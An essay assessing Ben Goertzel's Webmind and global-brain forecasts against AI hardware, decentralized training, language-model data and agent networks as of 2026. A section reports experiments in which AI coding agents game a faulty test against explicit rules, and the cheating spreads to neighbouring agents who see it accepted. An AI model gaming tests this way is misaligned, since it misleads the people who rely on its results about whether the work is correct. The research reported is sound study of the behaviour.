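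Goertzel's best defence is that creative research always involves dead ends. He wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as companies designing new chips sometimes do. The need for income pulled people away from the engine, so a richer company would probably have got further. But to finish within five years of early 1998, the team would have had to speed up the engine enormously, tune it and teach it in about two years, with no more surprises on the scale of the previous two.

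Goertzel compared his engineers to a team building the world's first rocket who run out of money just before fitting the nosecone. He imagined the investors replying that the engineers would only have to rebuild something else afterwards. The investors have the better argument, because the Webmind team had already rebuilt its system once and was doing so again. The comparison also assumes that the finished rocket would fly, but nobody knew whether a complete AI Engine would think.

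Webmind ran out of money partly because it repeatedly underestimated how much work remained. Each time, it planned for a shorter and cheaper project than the one it faced. In early 1999 the founders even tried to persuade their investors to put in less than they were offering.

### The successor projects

More than 30 of the Brazilian engineers and a handful of New Yorkers kept working after Webmind closed, many of them without pay. If a shortage of money was the only problem in 2001, one of their later projects should eventually have succeeded, since they had far longer than the 24 months in Goertzel's forecast. Those later projects therefore test the general approach better than the forecasts do.

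The first was Cognitive Bioscience, which Goertzel and about a dozen former Webmind staff were trying to fund in June 2001. It would sell software for analysing data on genes and proteins, and use the profits to pay for more ambitious AI. Goertzel thought molecular biology suited a young AI system because the data are rich and mostly understandable without human common sense. He expected that with $1 million the company would be profitable within about a year and have revenues of $20–80 million or more in 2003. Its software, Biomind, used the same core algorithms as the AI Engine but a completely different architecture.

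Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, introduced Goertzel as chief executive of two companies, Biomind and Novamente, and leader of OpenCog. Novamente had continued the Webmind team's work on general AI, and OpenCog began as an open-source release of part of Novamente's code. Their aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to learn and act across many domains, which Goertzel had called "real AI" in 2001.

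Goertzel also founded SingularityNET, which uses blockchains, a type of shared digital ledger, to distribute AI over a network. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) credits him with SingularityNET and the design of OpenCog. In his May 2021 CV, Goertzel (2021) listed himself as chief executive of SingularityNET and chairman of the foundation behind OpenCog.

OpenCog has its own successor, OpenCog Hyperon, which Goertzel described to UX Magazine as a framework for AGI that combines neural, symbolic and evolutionary methods. The interview is undated, but he discussed MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software that appeared in November 2024. He was therefore still describing a system for building AGI, rather than a finished AGI, more than 23 years after Webmind closed.

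These projects have produced working companies, open-source code, and a network for sharing AI. By December 2026, none of them had delivered the human-level mind that Webmind Inc. had scheduled for mid-2002. The general-purpose AI systems that people now use are language models, which came from a different line of research.

This counts against the approach, but Goertzel's teams changed the architecture substantially, so a failure of OpenCog does not prove that a faster Webmind would have failed too. They may also have been short of money again. In 2001 Goertzel feared becoming the Charles Babbage of AI, after the Victorian inventor whose computer was too complicated to build with the technology of his day. Slow computers are a less persuasive explanation, though, because at the rate of progress he assumed, the hardware would have made up a gap of several hundredfold by about 2014.

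In 2001 Goertzel observed that Cyc's developers had worked on it for 17 years and did not have "a heck of a lot to show for it". The same criticism now applies to his own line of systems, which runs from the first Webmind code to Hyperon and is 29 years old.

Goertzel has continued to give dates with conditions attached. His 2014 collection of essays is titled *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. The Singularity is the point at which technology advances too quickly for people to predict what comes next, and in 2001 he expected that an AI rewriting its own code would bring it about. Even counting from the book's publication, the ten years ended in 2024. The condition is vaguer than the one from 2001, because it is harder to establish whether people tried very hard than whether a company got its funding.

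## Has the Internet become a global brain since?

Most of Goertzel's 2001 forecasts for Webmind depended on funding that never came. His forecasts for the Internet as a whole did not depend on funding, and the dates he gave for them have all passed.

In *Wild Computing*, which he finished in March 1999, Goertzel expected the Net to become a "largely autonomous, globally distributed intelligent system" over "the next decade or two", or by 2019. He placed the first phase, when the Web mind would still be physically separate from people, "maybe five to twenty years down the line", or between 2004 and 2019. In his essay of about 1996, he had given the Net "the next couple decades" to mature, so the 1999 forecast moved the deadline from about 2016 to 2019.

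The shortest forecast is also the hardest to interpret. In April 2001 Goertzel bet on "no more than ten years" right after predicting that direct bargaining would replace the traditional economy. He may have meant only this new economy, or the whole change of the Net into a mind. Either way, the deadline was 2011. The economic forecast failed, since most people in 2011 still bought things from shops at prices the seller had set. The larger forecast is harder to judge because the result depends on what counts as success.

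### Explaining the parts by the whole

Goertzel's test was whether the best way to explain any one part of the Net would be to refer to the whole. Some parts now come close to meeting this test. A page's place in search results depends on links from other sites, and an online shop's recommendations depend on what millions of other customers have bought. Looking only at the page or the shop would leave out most of the explanation.

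But much of what happens online still has a more local explanation. When a website goes down, its engineers look for a fault in its software or at the company that hosts it. A new product page usually appears because somebody wants to sell the product. Goertzel's forecast was about "any one part" of the Net, so it fails by this standard.

The essay of about 1996 sets a stricter standard. Goertzel divided the Internet's history into phases: the exchange of text and files before the Web, then the Web itself, then an "Active Web" of running programs, in which "knowbots" do specialised jobs for their owners. The next phase, the global Web mind, would begin when all these programs formed one self-organising pattern, with memory and thought-like structures that nobody had programmed into any of the parts. He wrote that "we are almost there today".

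Goertzel's Active Web has arrived. AI agents, programs that plan and use tools with little human direction, now do far more for their owners than the knowbots he described. Judging whether the parts of the Internet have joined into a global brain requires examining where the computing power is, what knowledge the systems contain, and how the agents affect one another.

### Computing power in a few buildings

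In 1996, Goertzel gave a machine with 100,000 of the best chips as an example of one not worth building. Companies have since built machines on that scale. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Colossus 1 data centre had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip, in September 2024. Its owner doubled that within six months, and other sites then overtook it. As of June 2026, the record computing power for a single data centre had been doubling every seven months. Goertzel was right that such machines quickly fall behind, but their owners could still train models on them and add more chips.

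The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared it with a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimated the Huawei site's power capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then combined this with chip sales to estimate its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much, or roughly 1.1 million.

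Developers put so many chips in one place because the chips must constantly exchange data. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that during training, the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model, and share the update, several times a second. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would take 5,000 years with the simplest method and typical home upload speeds.

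Engineers have found ways to reduce the traffic. In a method called DiLoCo, each participating computer trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before synchronising with the others, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. Quality falls only slightly when a few computers take part, but the loss grows with the number of participants. A rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 computers would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result.

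At the end of 2025, the largest models trained from scratch over the Internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind a frontier model such as xAI's Grok 4. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Covenant-72B* the largest such run up to then, which was open to anyone. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of English text, according to the *Covenant-72B* model card. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants contributed eight Nvidia B200 chips each, and the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. At Cottier and Bye's rate of 2.5 H100s to one B200, the participants had the equivalent of about 400 H100s. Colossus 2 has nearly 3,000 times as many. A server with eight B200s is also very different from the home PCs that Goertzel wanted to recruit.

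Training over the Internet is growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued from the end of 2025, training over the Internet would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2030, mainly because the organisers would have to gather so many chips. The companies that already own huge numbers of chips can afford data centres, which are more efficient.

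Some evidence still supports Goertzel's idea. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had more computing power than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that rate would supply enough computing to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest site had less than 2% of them. No single machine comes near the total, as Goertzel said in 1996, although most of the remaining chips are in other data centres.

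His plan to send slow background work to scattered machines also has a modern counterpart. The company Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score best. The company coordinated more than 800 machines over the Internet, and the ones producing attempts used four times as much computing as the ones updating the model. Each attempt can run separately, even on a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter much less. This is close to what Webworld was supposed to do for schema learning, but the scattered machines were training a single model and don't form a mind together.

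### Web pages as memory

Goertzel's forecast about knowledge has held up much better. In *Wild Computing* he wrote that the Web mind's memory would be the "vast body of humanly-created Web pages", which he thought fairly represented human thought, knowledge and feeling. The Web mind would find subtle patterns in these pages and use those patterns to create new pages and links. He compared the result to Carl Jung's collective unconscious, a store of mental forms that Jung believed all humans share.

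Language models get much of their ability in a similar way. Their developers collect enormous amounts of text from the Internet and train a model to learn patterns that run through the writing of millions of people. Nobody has to enter the facts by hand or label the pages first. Writing in 1999, Goertzel made a very good guess about where a machine's general knowledge would come from.

Goertzel was less accurate about where the knowledge would be stored. A trained model holds the patterns in its parameters and would keep working if every page it had learned from disappeared, so the pages are more like textbooks than memory. An AI assistant that searches the Web does use it as a kind of external memory, but rival companies run many such assistants, each with its own model, so the Web itself still has no single store of patterns.

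Developers also train models on data other than Web pages. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) described a plan to train an openly documented model on 18 trillion tokens, including scientific data, computer code and data for training agents. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reported that this stage of training finished on 5 November 2026. The model was trained on about 16 times as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

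### What networks of AI agents do

For the Internet to become one mind, the programs on it would have to form something together. Big data centres and shared reading material would not be enough. Researchers have begun to test what happens when many agents can see one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads. The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing special code to get past a test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

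When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a cheat, 94% then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. Vaid planted one cheat and 64 honest agents in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% in that later round. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with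 2% of the others. That comparison alone could not prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, but the smaller experiments could, because Vaid changed only what the agents saw.

This is a real group effect, and it partly meets Goertzel's test. The same model, with the same parameters and instructions, behaved very differently depending on the agents around it, so studying one agent alone could not explain its cheating well. But the explanation is mostly the agent's six neighbours rather than the whole network. Vaid also compared tightly clustered networks with randomly linked ones. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

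The networks lacked most of what Goertzel expected of a mind. They had no goals of their own, and the cheating didn't let them do anything a lone agent couldn't. They also didn't retain the habit. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents who continued in the same conversation often cheated again, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

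These experiments also support only limited conclusions about the Internet. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, used only programming problems with a faulty test, and ran all the networks on a single OpenAI model. Models differ a lot in how they respond to such cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

A network comparable to a mind would have to gain abilities from its connections. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear this way. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, many agents that each fall short of general intelligence would achieve it together by dividing up the work. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none could produce alone. The first asks the second to find news and company filings, the third to extract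 the figures, and the fourth to analyse the trends, then writes the summary.

This closely resembles Goertzel's society of AI programs. He wanted the programs to share a language, and Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a similar role to standards such as MCP that let agents find and use one another's skills. They also expect commerce to drive the process, because a cheap specialist will often do a job well enough. They cite a 2019 paper that Goertzel co-wrote as one of the earlier accounts of distributed AGI. Even people could be part of the system, if the agents set the objectives and gave humans only narrow tasks.

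They also propose a better test than Goertzel's. The test is whether a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information would be another sign. They warn that there might be no clear moment when a global brain arrives.

The patchwork AGI hypothesis is plausible, but its being right would not be enough to make Goertzel's forecast true. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is for a future large-scale network, not the agents of 2025. They describe patchwork AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, which could mean a very capable economy with no self or common purpose. The hypothesis also becomes less plausible as single models improve, because there is less reason to divide a report among several models when one can write all of it.

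### The argument between Heylighen and Goertzel

People studying the global brain disagreed from early on about what to look for. In the summer of 2001, Heylighen organised the First Global Brain Workshop at the Free University of Brussels, partly at Goertzel's suggestion. Goertzel's talk drew on *Creating Internet Intelligence*, then unpublished. He later recalled two main disputes. Some participants thought the global brain already existed in much the same sense as it ever would, while others expected a dramatic change. They also disagreed about whether it would emerge by itself or somebody would have to engineer it. Goertzel proposed using a powerful AI as its "global workspace", a central hub that would apply all its parts to one hard problem.

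Goertzel returned to the subject in 2011, when he interviewed Heylighen for *H+ Magazine*. Heylighen took a middle position on both disputes. He said the global brain partly existed already, since it included people as well as their technology, and gave examples including Wikipedia and recommendation systems.

They disagreed more sharply about AGI. Goertzel expected someone, perhaps his own team, to build a human-level AGI within a few decades on a fairly modest network of computers, with the Internet as a background resource. Heylighen thought the Internet was the important part. He said such a system couldn't solve many real problems without the trillions of pieces of mostly human data on the Net. His colleague had mentioned Watson, IBM's question-answering program, and Heylighen suspected that it too depended on an enormous store of facts that people had collected.

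Goertzel agreed about Watson but thought it was a poor guide to AGI. Watson looked things up, whereas a real AGI would use what it read in its own thinking and produce ideas very different from anything on the Web. He predicted that AGI minds would eventually "dominate the [global brain's] dynamics" and outgrow its human part.

Heylighen was right about the data, since the systems that came closest to general intelligence over the next 15 years learned from a vast amount of human writing and did not use the designed architectures that Goertzel favoured. Heylighen had long been interested in pooled knowledge. Goertzel's profile of him, *Francis Heylighen*, describes his experiments with Johan Bollen, in which users' choices strengthened or weakened the links between pages until the links represented what the users collectively thought. The hope was that bad opinions would cancel out and good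 ones would reinforce each other, but Vaid's agents are a warning that bad opinions can reinforce each other too.

Much of the Web's text already existed in 2011, when Watson was the available example, but developers still needed a way to train systems on it and far more computing power. Heylighen had called it "merely a question of hardware implementation" whether an AGI ran on a local network or across the whole Internet, but the choice mattered greatly for training. He also held that real intelligence needs constant interaction with a complex environment, through people and their smartphones. Language models, however, learned a great deal from stored text before they interacted with anyone, and Vaid's agents ran on models whose parameters no longer changed.

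Goertzel was arguably right about the other half of the argument. Today's models do much more than look up answers; in Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code to do it. Their developers train them on concentrated hardware and connect them to the Net, which is roughly the arrangement he described. He also understood better than Heylighen what the Web was missing. Heylighen had once expected people to label Web pages so that computers could reason about them, and in 2011 he and Goertzel discussed why this had hardly happened. Goertzel suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI could do the labelling. Language models can now read ordinary pages without labels, which makes much of the labelling unnecessary.

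Goertzel's prediction that AGI would dominate the global brain is still open. He gave no date for it, and the few decades he allowed for building an AGI have not passed. In 2026 AI agents do a growing amount of work on the Internet, but mostly for the people and companies that run them.
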